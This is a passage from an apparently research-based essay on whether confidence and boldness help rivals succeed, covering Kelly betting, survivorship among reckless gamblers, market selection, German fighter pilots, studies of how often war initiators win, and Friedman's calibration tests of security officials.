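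Men who chose more aggressive policies were more confident in them (correlation 0.19, p = 0.006). The correlation was about the same size in the Afghan and Latin American crises taken separately, but close to zero in the hijacking. General optimism about life had no link with aggression, so the relationship was specific to confidence in the chosen policy.

The causal direction is unclear. People presumably chose force because they thought it would work, and anyone choosing a dangerous policy has reason to want better odds first. Johnson and colleagues considered this second explanation and rejected it, partly because Republicans tended to be more confident than Democrats who had chosen the same option, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Party also accounts for much of the main correlation, between confidence and aggression, since Republicans were higher on both and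 the correlation almost vanished within each party.

The scenarios had no outcomes, as the researchers point out, so nobody could tell whether a confident player was overconfident or would have won. Both studies support the claim that confident people enter more conflicts. The first provides no evidence that they perform better once in a conflict, and the second could not have tested this.

### Whether confidence improves performance

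The philosopher and psychologist William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by jumping across a crevasse. James thought the climber should believe he can make the jump, because the belief would make success more likely. Krueger and Heck use this example in *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a book by Don Moore, to introduce the case against James's view. Confident people often succeed, but ability could explain both their confidence and their success. If so, raising someone's confidence without raising their ability would not improve their performance.

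In experiments published in 2015, Tenney, Logg and Moore tested whether optimism improves performance. They led some people to expect a high score on a test and others to expect a low one. The optimists did no better, although people asked to predict the results thought they would. Optimism did make people more persistent, but it improved their performance much less than observers expected. People's tendency to overestimate what confidence can do may explain why leaders who show it are popular even when it achieves little.

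Confidence can also reduce effort outside economists' models. Krueger and Heck cite work by Vancouver, More and Yoder on how people divide their time and energy between tasks. People put little effort into a task they thought was beyond them, much more once it seemed possible, and less again as they became more confident still. The pattern is much the same in Tullock's contest, where confidence encourages those who think they are losing and makes those who think they are winning complacent.

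The best evidence that confidence helps under pressure comes from sport. In an experiment published by Weinberg, Gould and Jackson in 1979, volunteers tried to hold a leg outstretched for longer than an opponent who was secretly working with the researchers. Some volunteers heard that the opponent had recently injured a knee, and others that the opponent was a track athlete. The researchers arranged for every volunteer to lose. Those who expected a weak opponent held out longer, particularly after losing once. The researchers assigned the two stories at random, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the result.

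Holding up a leg takes almost nothing but persistence, though, which was the one thing that optimism improved in experiments by Tenney, Logg and Moore. More complicated sports also depend on skill and judgement. In 2003, Woodman and Hardy pooled 48 studies of athletes and found a correlation of 0.24 between self-confidence before a competition and performance in it, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance. Some of this correlation must arise because athletes know when they are in good form.

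Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, offer some indirect evidence that confidence helps the weaker side. Using data from real tournaments, they found that a skill gap worsened the weaker contestant's performance and improved the stronger one's. If weaker contestants do badly because the gap discourages them, those who don't notice it might perform closer to their best. But the stronger contestants showed no sign of the complacency that Tullock's model predicts for a side that thinks it is well ahead.

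Armies need both persistence and judgement, often from different people. Like the volunteers with outstretched legs, a platoon under fire may hold out longer if it believes its opponent is weak. The commander deciding whether the position is worth holding gains nothing from that belief. The platoon's persistence may win the battle if the enemy is close to giving up, but if the enemy is as strong as it looked, the platoon will suffer more casualties before losing the position anyway.

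## Gambling over many rounds: luck, ruin and survival

Luck, rather than effort or skill, decides some contests. Fog can hide an attack, or a stray shell can kill a general, and the side that was likely to lose wins. Rivals can often choose how much to leave to luck, and bold ones tend to leave more.

### Luck in a single contest

Suppose luck in a contest follows a bell curve, and the stronger side's advantage equals one standard deviation of that luck. The weaker side wins 16% of the time. If it switches to a riskier plan that doubles the spread of luck but leaves its average performance unchanged, it wins 31% of the time. The riskier plan may be worth choosing even if it is worse on average. If it also made the stronger side's advantage 50% larger, the weaker side would still win 23% of the time.

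*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) applies this reasoning to sport. A team that expects to lose should accept a lower average score in return for more variation. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) illustrates the choice with two-point and three-point shots, the latter being harder to make. If a team makes 60% of its two-point shots and 40% of its three-point shots, either kind brings 1.2 points on average. The table shows such a team's chance of scoring the points it needs from its last ten shots.

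| Points needed | Only two-point shots | Only three-point shots |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | 17% |
| 8 | 95% | 83% |

If the team made only 35% of its three-point shots, it would score less on average by taking them, but its chance of getting 18 points would still be 9%.

A rival that judged its strength accurately would therefore gamble when it was behind and play safe when it was ahead. Overconfidence can make a weaker side play safe too. If it believes it is one standard deviation ahead when it is actually one behind, it will choose the safe plan and expect to win 84% of the time, though its real chance is 16%. A stronger side that gambles because it likes risk also hurts its chances. If it is one standard deviation ahead, doubling the spread of luck cuts its chance of winning from 84% to 69%.

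Low risk aversion makes no difference if victory and defeat are the only possible outcomes, because anyone who prefers victory will choose the plan that makes it more likely. It matters when a gamble can make defeat worse. For example, an outnumbered army may have to choose between an orderly retreat and a counterattack that will probably destroy it but is its only chance of victory. A cautious commander might retreat, while a less risk-averse one might attack. A leader who expects to lose office after any defeat might also attack.

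### Growth and ruin

Most rivals compete more than once, and what they keep from one contest limits what they can stake on the next. The mathematics of this problem comes from gambling. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives the results of events over a private but error-prone wire before the betting closes. The gambler has an advantage and must decide how much to bet.

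Suppose the gambler has a 60% chance of winning each round, gets back twice the stake after a win and loses the stake otherwise. The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and stakes the same share of their fortune every round.

| Share staked | Long-run growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Average after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
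| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 51 |
| 50% | −3.3% | 0.03 | 14,000 |
| 100% | ruin | 0 | 83 million |

Larger stakes always raise the gamblers' average wealth, but above a certain point they make almost everyone poorer. A few extremely lucky gamblers account for nearly all of the average. For the rest, large losses are hard to recover from. A gambler who starts with 100 and stakes half of their money each round has 150 after a win, but only 75 if they lose the next round. Ten typical rounds, with six wins and four losses, turn 100 into 122 for someone who stakes a fifth each round and into 71 for someone who stakes half.

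If *f* is the share staked, the long-run growth rate is 0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is highest when *f* is 20%, which is twice the chance of winning minus one, and becomes negative when *f* is above about 39%. Kelly showed that a gambler who always stakes the growth-maximizing share will eventually get ahead of one who always stakes any other share, and stay ahead, if both play forever. According to *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016), the ratio of the first gambler's fortune to the second's will also grow without limit.

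Low risk aversion can therefore be ruinous even for a gambler who judges the odds correctly. A risk-neutral gambler, who wants the highest average, will stake everything every time. The strongly risk-averse person described earlier, who values money at its square root, would stake 38%, and their fortune would hardly grow. The less averse person, with an exponent of 0.8, would stake 77% and lose about 21% a round in the long run. Someone who valued every doubling of their fortune equally would be more cautious than either of them and would choose the best stake, 20%.

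Overconfidence also leads gamblers to stake too much. A gambler who uses Kelly's rule but thinks the chance of winning is 75% instead of 60% will stake half their money on each bet and slowly go broke. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a simple approximation for bets with a small advantage. If the true chance of winning is 0.5 + *δ* and the gambler stakes a share *a* of their money, the growth rate is about 2*aδ* − *a*²/2. The best stake is 2*δ*. A gambler who overestimates or underestimates *δ* by 50% loses a quarter of the possible growth. Small errors in either direction are equally harmful, but a large overestimate is worse than a large underestimate. The worst an underconfident gambler can do is refuse to bet, which leaves their money unchanged. An overconfident gambler who thinks the advantage is twice its real size gains nothing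 in the long run, and one who overestimates it further loses money.

These results assume that the gambler can bet the winnings again. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest what he wins. This gambler should choose the bet with the highest average return. A government is in a similar position if winning or losing this conflict will leave it with much the same strength for the next one. It can then reasonably be risk-neutral, but misjudging its odds would still hurt it. The size of the stake also helps explain the lottery effect in the simulation of warring states, where bold states fought often but risked only one province in each war.

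Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people handle such bets. They gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, and let them bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. They told everyone that the coin came up heads 60% of the time, and paid out each person's final balance, up to $250. In simulations, a player who always bet between 10% and 20% of their money on heads reached the maximum about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the participants reached it, and 28% went bust.

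The participants were not especially bold on average, with a mean bet of 15% of what they had. But their bets were erratic, and 18 of them bet everything on a single flip at some point. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, even though tails was the losing side. One reckless decision can ruin even a rival who is usually moderate.

### Why the leader may be reckless

Suppose 1,000 gamblers each have their own coin and stake all their money in every round. After ten rounds, about six of them will have won every time and will have 1,024 times their starting money, while the rest will have nothing. Now add 1,000 cautious gamblers who stake a fifth of their money each time. Even one who won all ten rounds would have only 6.2 times their starting money, so every reckless survivor is richer than every cautious gambler.

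Recklessness ruined more than 99% of the people in this field who tried it, but an observer who studied only the richest would conclude that success requires it. Studies of great conquerors or famous entrepreneurs can mislead in the same way, because fewer biographies are written about people who failed.

The chance that a reckless gambler leads depends heavily on how many there are. With 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one survives ten rounds is 99.8%. With 100 it is 45%, and with only one it is 0.6%. A rivalry between two great powers resembles the case with one gambler. One of the powers may have a bold government, but there is no crowd of similar governments to produce a lucky survivor. A large field helps only if its members' luck is independent. If all 1,000 reckless gamblers bet on the same coin, they survive or fail together, and the chance that any of them leads falls to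 0.6%.

The chance that any of the 1,000 reckless gamblers is left after twenty rounds is less than 4%. Moderate overbetting takes longer to fail. If one gambler stakes half and another stakes a fifth on the same coin, the bolder one is ahead 60% of the time after one round, 38% after ten and 6% after a hundred. So a few early victories are weak evidence that a bold rival has chosen a good strategy.

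### Which attitudes to risk survive

A lucky leader can influence later contests if others copy it or if it leaves more descendants. Many biologists and economists have supposed that winner-take-all contests therefore favour risk-takers. In 1996 the economist Arthur Robson published a model in which males can gamble with their wealth and females choose males who are richer than others. If the males gamble at all, they choose very risky gambles.

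Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that the general claim was wrong for small groups. In their model, each competitor inherits a preference for a particular gamble, and the highest scorer in each group produces all of that group's offspring. Suppose that cautious competitors always score 1 and meet gamblers in pairs. A gambler who scores 1.5 two times in three, and otherwise nothing, has the same average score but wins two meetings in three, so gamblers take over. A gambler who instead scores 2.5 one time in three, and otherwise 0.25, also averages 1 but loses two meetings in three, so cautious competitors take over. With two rivals, a gamble succeeds if it beats the alternative more than half the time, regardless of the margin.

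Gambling can be an advantage in larger groups. In a group of ten, a lone gambler with a one-in-three chance of scoring 2.5 beats nine cautious competitors a third of the time, whereas an equal contest would give each competitor a one-in-ten chance. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, the gamble with the best chance of reaching the very highest scores takes over, even if it usually ends badly.

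The result is weaker when the entire population competes in a single contest. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 with equal chance and another scores 0 or 2. In a large population, somebody almost always scores 2, so a tie-break among the top scorers decides who wins. The better low score therefore gives the first type almost no advantage, and each type dominates about half the time. Dekel and Scotchmer could show that a gamble prevails in these contests only if it can reach scores its competitors cannot. They call the evidence that humans inherited such preferences indirect. Male elephant seals come close to a winner-take-all contest, since only about 9% of those in one study ever bred, but great powers do not compete in this way.

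*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) lets competitors choose both their effort and the kind of luck that affects their results. For a wide range of effort costs, average effort was highest when the top performer received the whole prize. Winner-take-all prizes therefore do not necessarily encourage competitors to gamble more and try less.

#### Selection in markets

Financial markets offer another test, because traders who make good bets gain wealth from those who make bad ones. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) reviews the theory. The main result applies to complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome. If traders are equally patient and total wealth stays within limits, those with accurate beliefs survive and drive out the rest. Attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

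In the simplest example, traders divide their investments between two outcomes according to how likely they think each one is. Suppose one outcome happens 60% of the time, and an accurate trader competes with an overconfident one who thinks it happens 80% of the time. The overconfident trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's grows by a third each time that outcome happens and halves each time it doesn't. If they start with equal wealth, the overconfident trader will have about a third as much as the accurate one after ten typical rounds, and about 0.5% as much after fifty.

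Attitudes to risk have no effect here partly because all the model's traders are at least somewhat risk-averse, and none would risk ending up with nothing. Prices also adjust to traders' beliefs. Once prices match the true odds, an accurate trader has no reason to bet against them, however little it minds risk. The gamblers with the 60% coin, by contrast, could keep betting too much at favourable odds until they were ruined.

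De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, argued by contrast that traders who underestimate how much returns vary could come to own most of the wealth, provided that they did not affect prices. These traders take too much risk and can earn more on average than accurate traders with similar risk aversion.

Blume and Easley object that if overconfident traders owned most of the wealth, they would affect prices, and accurate traders could then profit from their mistakes. In De Long and colleagues' account, each overconfident trader's share of wealth eventually falls, but a lucky few grow so quickly that the group's share rises. Blume and Easley reply that this requires an infinite number of traders, because in any finite population the lucky few eventually run out of luck too.

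The gamblers' results partly support both arguments. After ten rounds, the 1,000 reckless gamblers would on average hold about four fifths of all the money, with six of them holding almost all of that share. After twenty rounds, all 1,000 would probably have nothing. Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but a rivalry may end before then.

Overconfident traders can also survive when accurate traders cannot bet against them. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders can save only by buying a single asset. One knows that its value will double, and the other thinks it will triple. The optimist saves more, and the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2% in ten periods. Similarly, a government that overrates the return on its shipyards could outgrow a more realistic rival by investing more. *On the survival of overconfident traders in a competitive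 securities market* adds that overconfident traders are better than rational ones at exploiting the price errors that other traders cause. As in the claiming game, overconfidence may help by offsetting caution.

In some models of economies that grow without limit, who survives depends on what the models call risk aversion. It affects survival because it also determines how willing people are to postpone spending. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing happens even when the future is certain.

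### Fighter pilots and their rivals

Unlike gamblers and traders, who risk only money, fighter pilots risk their lives. In *Killer Incentives*, Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) studied the records of 5,081 German fighter pilots in the Second World War, all of whom had shot down at least one aircraft. The German armed forces' daily bulletin, also broadcast on the radio, occasionally praised a soldier by name, but only 60 fighter pilots received this honour. Ager and colleagues examined how a pilot's mention affected his former peers, who had once flown in the same squadron as him but no longer did. This helped to separate the effect of rivalry from that of weather or enemy activity, which affect everyone in a squadron.

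In normal months, the former peers shot down an average of 0.7 aircraft and had a 2.7% chance of dying. In months when the bulletin named someone they had flown with, these figures rose to 1.4 aircraft and 4.1%. To check that the honour itself was responsible, the researchers identified pilots who had performed about as well but whom the bulletin had not named. Those pilots' former peers showed no similar reaction, and they are the comparison group for the results below.

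| After the bulletin named a former peer | Ordinary pilots (bottom 80%) | Top pilots (top 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average victories per month in the sample | 0.50 | 2.41 |
| Extra victories per month | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Monthly risk of leaving the records | 2.6 times as high | 1.8 times as high (not statistically significant) |

Pilots who left the records had usually died or suffered permanent injury. For ordinary pilots, victories rose by about half while the risk of loss more than doubled, so Germany lost more of these pilots for each aircraft they shot down. Top pilots gained far more victories, but the estimate of their extra risk is too imprecise to show whether they faced none or nearly as much as ordinary pilots.

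Pilots could have improved their scores by flying more often or taking more risks on each flight, and they seem to have done both. Few flight logs survive, but 14 pilots with usable logs spent a larger share of their flights in combat after the bulletin named a former peer. In the main data, the number of pilots lost per day with a victory also rose, which suggests that they were attacking from worse positions or staying too long. The study did not measure confidence, so the pilots may have known how dangerous this was. Their behaviour is closer to low risk aversion than to overconfidence.

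The famous aces had also survived a very large gamble. The best 5% of pilots scored 43% of the victories, while about four fifths of pilots disappeared from the records before the war ended. Skill must explain much of the difference in victories, but a pilot shot down early had no chance to build up a high score.

About 600 of the 1,000 reckless gamblers would win each round, so if they all shared their money equally after every round, their common fund would grow by roughly 20% a round with almost no danger of ruin. Similarly, a commander with thousands of pilots can gain from risks that no single pilot would be wise to take, as long as the victories are worth more than the pilots lost. Ager and colleagues could not calculate whether they were, because the answer depends on the cost and quality of replacements. By May 1944, Germany was losing a quarter of its fighter pilots every month and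 sending new ones into combat with less than half the flying hours of their British and American opponents.

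## How often states win the wars they start

Few governments start enough wars for anyone to judge from their record whether boldness helps them win, so researchers pool the wars of many states and count how often the initiator, the state that starts the war, wins. Their answers range from about one war in six to almost three in four. The researchers study different wars, and they disagree about who started them and what counts as winning.

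### The main counts

Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?* (2005), studied 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Initiators won 55% of them. They won 73% of the 32 wars up to 1900, 43% of the 47 wars after 1900, and 33% of the 23 wars since 1945. Assuming that states start wars intending to win, Lindley and Schildkraut concluded that miscalculation now dominates decisions to go to war.

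Each of these percentages is the average of figures from two databases that record who won. One comes from the Correlates of War project, which catalogues wars since 1816, and the other is a related list of military disputes. The first lists 48 victories for initiators and the second only 39, mainly because the second records more wars as stalemates or unclear.

In *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, the sociologist Mann (2023) collected several other counts. The table includes those by Reiter and Stam, Lebow, and White, as well as Lindley and Schildkraut's results from each database.

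| Count | Won | Lost | Drew or unclear | Won, of all | Won, leaving out draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reiter and Stam, 1816–1988 | 56 | 30 | 17 | 54% | 65% |
| Lindley and Schildkraut, first database | 48 | 24 | 7 | 61% | 67% |
| Lindley and Schildkraut, second database | 39 | 24 | 16 | 49% | 62% |
| Lebow, since 1648 | 46 | 45 | 6 | 47% | 51% |
| White, twentieth century | 5 | 20 | 5 | 17% | 20% |

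Mann treats draws as defeats, because both sides lose lives and money, and puts the overall chance of success at around 50%. White's figure is far below the others. He counted "aggressors", and if historians are more likely to call a state an aggressor after it has lost, that would lower his success rate.

In an older count by Small and Singer, which Mann also describes, initiators won 34 of 49 wars between 1816 and 1965, but their success varied greatly with the opponent. Major powers won 17 of the 18 wars they started against minor powers, and minor powers won 14 of the 21 they started against each other. Major powers that attacked other major powers won only 3 of 8. Much of the initiators' success therefore came from unequal fights, which even a cautious leader would have expected to win.

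Strong initiators did much worse when other states joined the war. In Lindley and Schildkraut's data, initiators at least three times as strong as their target won 72% of the wars that no other state joined, but only 25% of the eight that others did. These numbers are small, but they support the objection that the simulation of warring states favoured conquerors by leaving out defensive alliances.

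In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), Lebow looked separately at nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers. The initiators lost eight. (Mann says all nine, but Lebow credits Prussia with winning the War of the Austrian Succession.) In six of the nine, the initiator expected a short war against a weaker state and did not foresee that others would intervene. These nine wars caused about 90% of the casualties in wars involving great powers. A state that wins four small wars and loses a world war has won 80% of its wars, but it may lose far more in the one defeat than it gained from the four victories.

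### Who started the war

Lindley and Schildkraut considered three definitions of an initiator: the side that made the first attack in strength, the side that took the first military action of any kind, or the side that wanted to overturn the status quo. The first two definitions give different initiators in 22 of the 79 wars. Under the second, Poland started the Second World War. They mainly used the third definition, and used the first when both sides wanted change.

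Because of this choice, they list Egypt as the initiator of the Sinai War in 1956, and Egypt, Jordan and Syria as the initiators of the Six-Day War in 1967, although Israel attacked first in both. They also list North Vietnam as the initiator of the Vietnam War, so a war that many people regard as a disastrous American miscalculation counts as a success for the initiator.

*A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010) describes four wars that democracies started and won: Poland's war with Soviet Russia in 1920 and Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982. Lindley and Schildkraut name the other side as the initiator in all four, and record three defeats and a draw for those initiators. The same wars can therefore be used as evidence for or against the claim that states tend to win the wars they start.

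Such disagreements partly cancel out over many wars. Counting whoever made the first attack in strength as the initiator reverses five results among Lindley and Schildkraut's 23 wars since 1945. Israel in 1956 and 1967 and El Salvador in 1969 become initiators that won, while the United States in Vietnam and India in 1965 become initiators that lost. By the Correlates of War project's verdicts, initiators then have nine victories, eight defeats and six draws, instead of eight, nine and six.

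Lindley and Schildkraut also found that the success rate of states that started wars declined after 1900 under every combination of definitions they tried. It fell from 56% to 38% under the combination that gave the lowest rates, and from 75% to 53% under the one that gave the highest. The decline is therefore much better established than the success rate in any one period.

### What counts as a victory

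Lindley and Schildkraut report a "67% loss rate" for initiators since 1945, but this counts draws as losses. By their figures, initiators lost 39% of these wars, and another 28% ended without a clear winner. In wars that did have a clear winner, initiators won a little under half the time, compared with nearly 80% up to 1900. More frequent draws explain some of the decline in initiators' win rate, but most of it remains when draws are excluded.

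A draw or even a defeat can serve a government's purpose. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, and one database records the result as a defeat and the other as a stalemate. But Israel suffered such heavy losses that a peace treaty became possible, and the treaty returned the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. Many historians think President Anwar Sadat never expected to win on the battlefield and wanted to force a negotiation.

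In the introduction to *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), Lebow writes that states that started wars since 1648 won only about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. His data for that period cover wars with over 1,000 deaths that involved at least one great or rising power. In the new book, he examines 88 uses of force since 1945, including interventions that other researchers leave out, and reports miscalculation in nearly three quarters of them.

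Political success is harder to judge than military success because the verdict can change. Reiter points out that the American invasion of Iraq looked beneficial to the United States in December 2003, after the capture of Saddam Hussein, and disastrous by 2005. Writing in 2010, he thought it might look beneficial again by 2014 if Iraq became stable and reasonably democratic. In a postscript to the new book, Lebow says he left out the 2025 Israeli and American bombing of Iran because it was too soon to assess the damage. Reiter prefers to judge success by which side had better achieved its military aims by the end of the war. This is easier to agree on, but it is a poor measure of whether starting the war was a good decision.

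Results also depend on where one war ends and the next begins. If the Second World War in Europe is a single war, Germany started it and lost. But Desch (2002) argues in *Democracy and Victory* that it contained at least three separate conflicts, and that Germany decisively won the first, the Battle of France. Reiter lists German victories over seven countries, from Poland to Greece. Counting each campaign separately would therefore give Germany many wins before its final defeat. Similarly, Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990 but lost the larger war that followed, and Lindley and Schildkraut record only the defeat.

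### Why the trends conflict

In a study that Lindley and Schildkraut summarize, Wang and Ray counted 105 wars involving great powers since 1495. The states that started them won 56%, 52% and 53% of the wars in the first three centuries, 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth. By this count, states that start wars seem to have become more likely to win over five centuries, but Lindley and Schildkraut find that they have become much less likely to win.

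Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their starting dates. Both find that initiators won about three quarters of their wars in the nineteenth century and a smaller share afterwards. Lindley and Schildkraut start near that peak and so find only the decline, while Wang and Ray start three centuries earlier, when initiators won little more than half the time.

The studies still disagree about how far success fell in the twentieth century. This may be partly because Wang and Ray leave out wars between smaller states, and great powers can often choose weak opponents. But that is probably not the whole explanation, because Lindley and Schildkraut find a steep fall even among initiators at least three times as strong as their targets. These states had won about 80% of their wars by 1900, but have won only 42% since 1945. Lebow suggests that success fell partly because an invader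 once had only to defeat an army, but now often has to control a hostile population that receives weapons from abroad.

Lindley and Schildkraut also argue that states have failed to learn, since they kept starting wars at a steady rate while their chances of winning fell. However, Nevin (1996) found in *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences* that individual states do respond to results. In data going back to 1495, states started a larger share of their wars after a series of victories and a smaller share after a series of defeats. Initiators are therefore not a random sample of states, because many have recently won. Some of them won by luck, and they will tend to do worse next time even if they are no more confident than before.

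### Democracies and the choice of wars

Democracies have a better record than most states. In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam (2002) found that democracies win about 80% of the wars they fight. They think this is partly because elected leaders choose their wars more carefully. A president who starts a war and loses it is likely to lose office, while a dictator can often stay in power through repression. Elected leaders may also get better information, because they have a free press and generals who are less afraid to give bad news.

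Desch disputes this. By his count, democracies won 23 of the 28 wars they fought to a decision (82%), or 74% if three draws are included. He argues that democracies were much stronger than their enemies in some of these wars, and in others a non-democratic ally did most of the fighting, as the Soviet Union did against Germany. But Reiter and Stam controlled for other influences on the outcome, and Reiter cites many later studies that support them. Reed and Clark (2000), in *War Initiators and War Winners*, add that choosing opponents carefully and fighting well could both contribute to the result.

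If Reiter and Stam are right, hesitation improves a state's success rate, but a higher success rate does not always mean greater gains. Suppose two leaders each have ten opportunities to attack, with chances of victory of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Both judge these chances correctly. The cautious leader attacks only if the chance is above 70%, and the bold one attacks if it is above 30%.

| | Cautious leader | Bold leader |
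|---|---|---|
| Wars started | 3 | 7 |
| Average number of victories | 2.55 | 4.55 |
| Share of wars won | 85% | 65% |
| Total gain if victory brings 100 and each war costs 40 | 135 | 175 |
| Total gain if victory brings 100 and each war costs 60 | 75 | 35 |

The bold leader wins a smaller share of wars whether fighting causes large or small losses, but gains more overall if the losses are small. The overconfident states in the simulation also lost a larger share of their wars than states with accurate assessments, yet they took over the map. Boldness can therefore be an advantage even with a low success rate. To rule out an advantage, one would also need to know how much states gained from their victories and how much they lost by fighting.

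### Inferring overconfidence from defeat

A low success rate does not show that leaders in general overestimate their chances. Suppose 1,000 states are each considering an attack, and each has a 40% chance of winning. Half think their chance is 60% and half think it is 20%, so their estimates are too high as often as they are too low. Only states that put their chance above 50% attack, so all the attackers are states that overestimated their chance.

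The 500 attackers expect to win 60% of their wars, or 300, but they win only 200. A historian who studied them would find them much too optimistic. Yet the average estimate across all 1,000 states is 40%, which is exactly right. The other 500 states are too pessimistic by just as much, but they stay at peace, so no list of wars includes them. This selection effect resembles the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the object is worth, even if the bidders as a group have not.

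Suppose that every state overestimates its chance by a further 15 points. Half of them think their chance is 75% and half think it is 35%. The same 500 attack, and they still win 40% of their wars. If the extra overestimate is 35 points, the estimates become 95% and 55%, so all 1,000 states attack. There are now twice as many wars, but the success rate is still 40%. In this example, a researcher can't tell from outcomes alone whether states are overconfident or the average state judges its chances correctly. The researcher would also need the estimates of the states that stayed at peace.

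The attackers in the first version of the example could still have avoided their mistake. A government that knew states in its position won 40% of the time would have trusted that figure more than its own staff's estimate of 60%. But the pessimistic states also made the mistake of relying too much on one estimate. Lebow acknowledges that miscalculation can also prevent wars, when leaders exaggerate the enemy's strength or determination, but his new book examines only the miscalculations that lead to war.

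#### Hindsight

Lindley and Schildkraut count every state that starts a war and loses as having miscalculated, even if its government made the best possible use of its information. This spares them from judging each government's reasoning. But if 100 governments correctly put their chance of winning at 70% and attack, about 30 will lose, and the rule counts all 30 as miscalculations.

They reply that bad luck may explain some defeats but cannot explain the long decline, because there is no reason for initiators' luck to worsen over time. This argument against luck is convincing, but governments might also have come to accept worse odds knowingly. Such low risk aversion would lower the success rate just as overconfidence would.

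Lebow's case studies are better evidence of overconfidence, because they examine what leaders knew beforehand, and ignoring warnings is a fault even in a leader who goes on to win. He argues that good information was often available but leaders ignored it. They asked subordinates for encouragement and became insensitive to warnings, as in Germany and Austria in 1914 and Argentina before its 1982 invasion of the Falklands.

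But a researcher who knows that a war ended badly can easily notice the warnings that came true and overlook the ones that did not. Lebow admits that some misjudgements become apparent only in retrospect. In his earlier article he also conceded that knowing which powers lost their wars influences historians' views about which powers were in decline. One safeguard would be to have readers judge each government's planning from prewar documents, without telling them who won.

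The length of a war is also ambiguous evidence of overconfidence. Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, studied 104 wars and found that initiators did worse the longer the fighting lasted. This could happen because initiators hoped for a quick victory and met more resistance than they expected. But it could also happen if they judged their chances accurately, because those with an overwhelming advantage tend to win quickly, and the wars that continue are mostly the difficult ones.

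#### Successes that leave no war behind

A count of wars leaves out threats that succeeded without one. Lindley and Schildkraut's list includes Germany's defeat in the war that began in September 1939, but not its earlier gains in Austria and Czechoslovakia, which it made without fighting a war.

The 79 wars also exclude easy victories that caused fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, such as the American invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, which overthrew their governments within weeks. Lebow's new data set partly corrects this by including interventions. Even so, the political scientist John Mueller, in a comment on *Why Nations Still Fight*, says that most of its 88 uses of force failed militarily and that political failure was especially common. Leaving out small wars therefore does not fully explain the low success rate, although successful threats are still missing from the data.

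#### When the alternative is worse

When peace looks even worse, a government may start a war that it will probably lose. Suppose it would lose 40 by doing nothing, gain 60 from a victory and lose 60 in a defeat. With a one-in-five chance of winning, it would lose 36 on average by attacking, so even a risk-neutral government with accurate beliefs should attack. Many Japanese leaders saw their position this way in 1941, when an American-led embargo was cutting off their oil. Lebow replies that Japan had brought the embargo on itself by trying to dominate Asia. If so, the error may have been the earlier decision to invade China rather than the decision to attack the United States.

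Lindley and Schildkraut object that victory would nearly always serve a leader's goals better than defeat, and that they know of nobody who thinks losing wars has increasingly become the least bad option. But a leader chooses between gambling on war and accepting whatever peace is available, and lists of war outcomes don't show what that peace would have been.

### The comparison that is needed

To test whether boldness helps, researchers would have to compare bold and cautious leaders with similar strength, opponents, allies and alternatives to war. They would have to measure each leader's boldness before anyone knew the result, using something other than the decision to attack. They would also have to separate leaders who overestimated their chances from those who knew the odds and accepted them.

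The comparison would have to include leaders who stayed at peace and leaders who got what they wanted by threatening war. Instead of counting victories, researchers would add up what each leader gained and lost over their whole time in office. This would include both a cautious leader who gave up a province to avoid a war and the rival who gained it.

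## Whether bolder leaders do worse

No study makes this whole comparison, but several measure a person's confidence, personality or political position separately from the decision to attack. Most of these studies show who is more willing to fight, and few compare what the fighting achieved.

### How sure officials are and how often they are right

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested the judgement of 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. About three quarters were serving in the military and the rest were civilians, all studying at one of four defence colleges in North America and Europe. In tests run between 2015 and 2023, each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than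 the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

When officials said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. The table compares the officials with two other groups.

| Stated chance | True, for officials | True, for members of the public | True, for volunteer forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
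| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The members of the public took one of the same surveys online. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. They answered different questions, so they may have done better partly because their questions were easier.

Friedman scored each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% and is right 57% of the time scores 0.35 on average, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. More than two thirds of the officials scored worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. The most certain officials also tended to be the least accurate.

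Errors of this size could easily change a decision about war. If victory is worth 100 and fighting brings losses of 70, win or lose, an attack with a 90% chance of success gains 20 on average, but one with a 57% chance loses 13.
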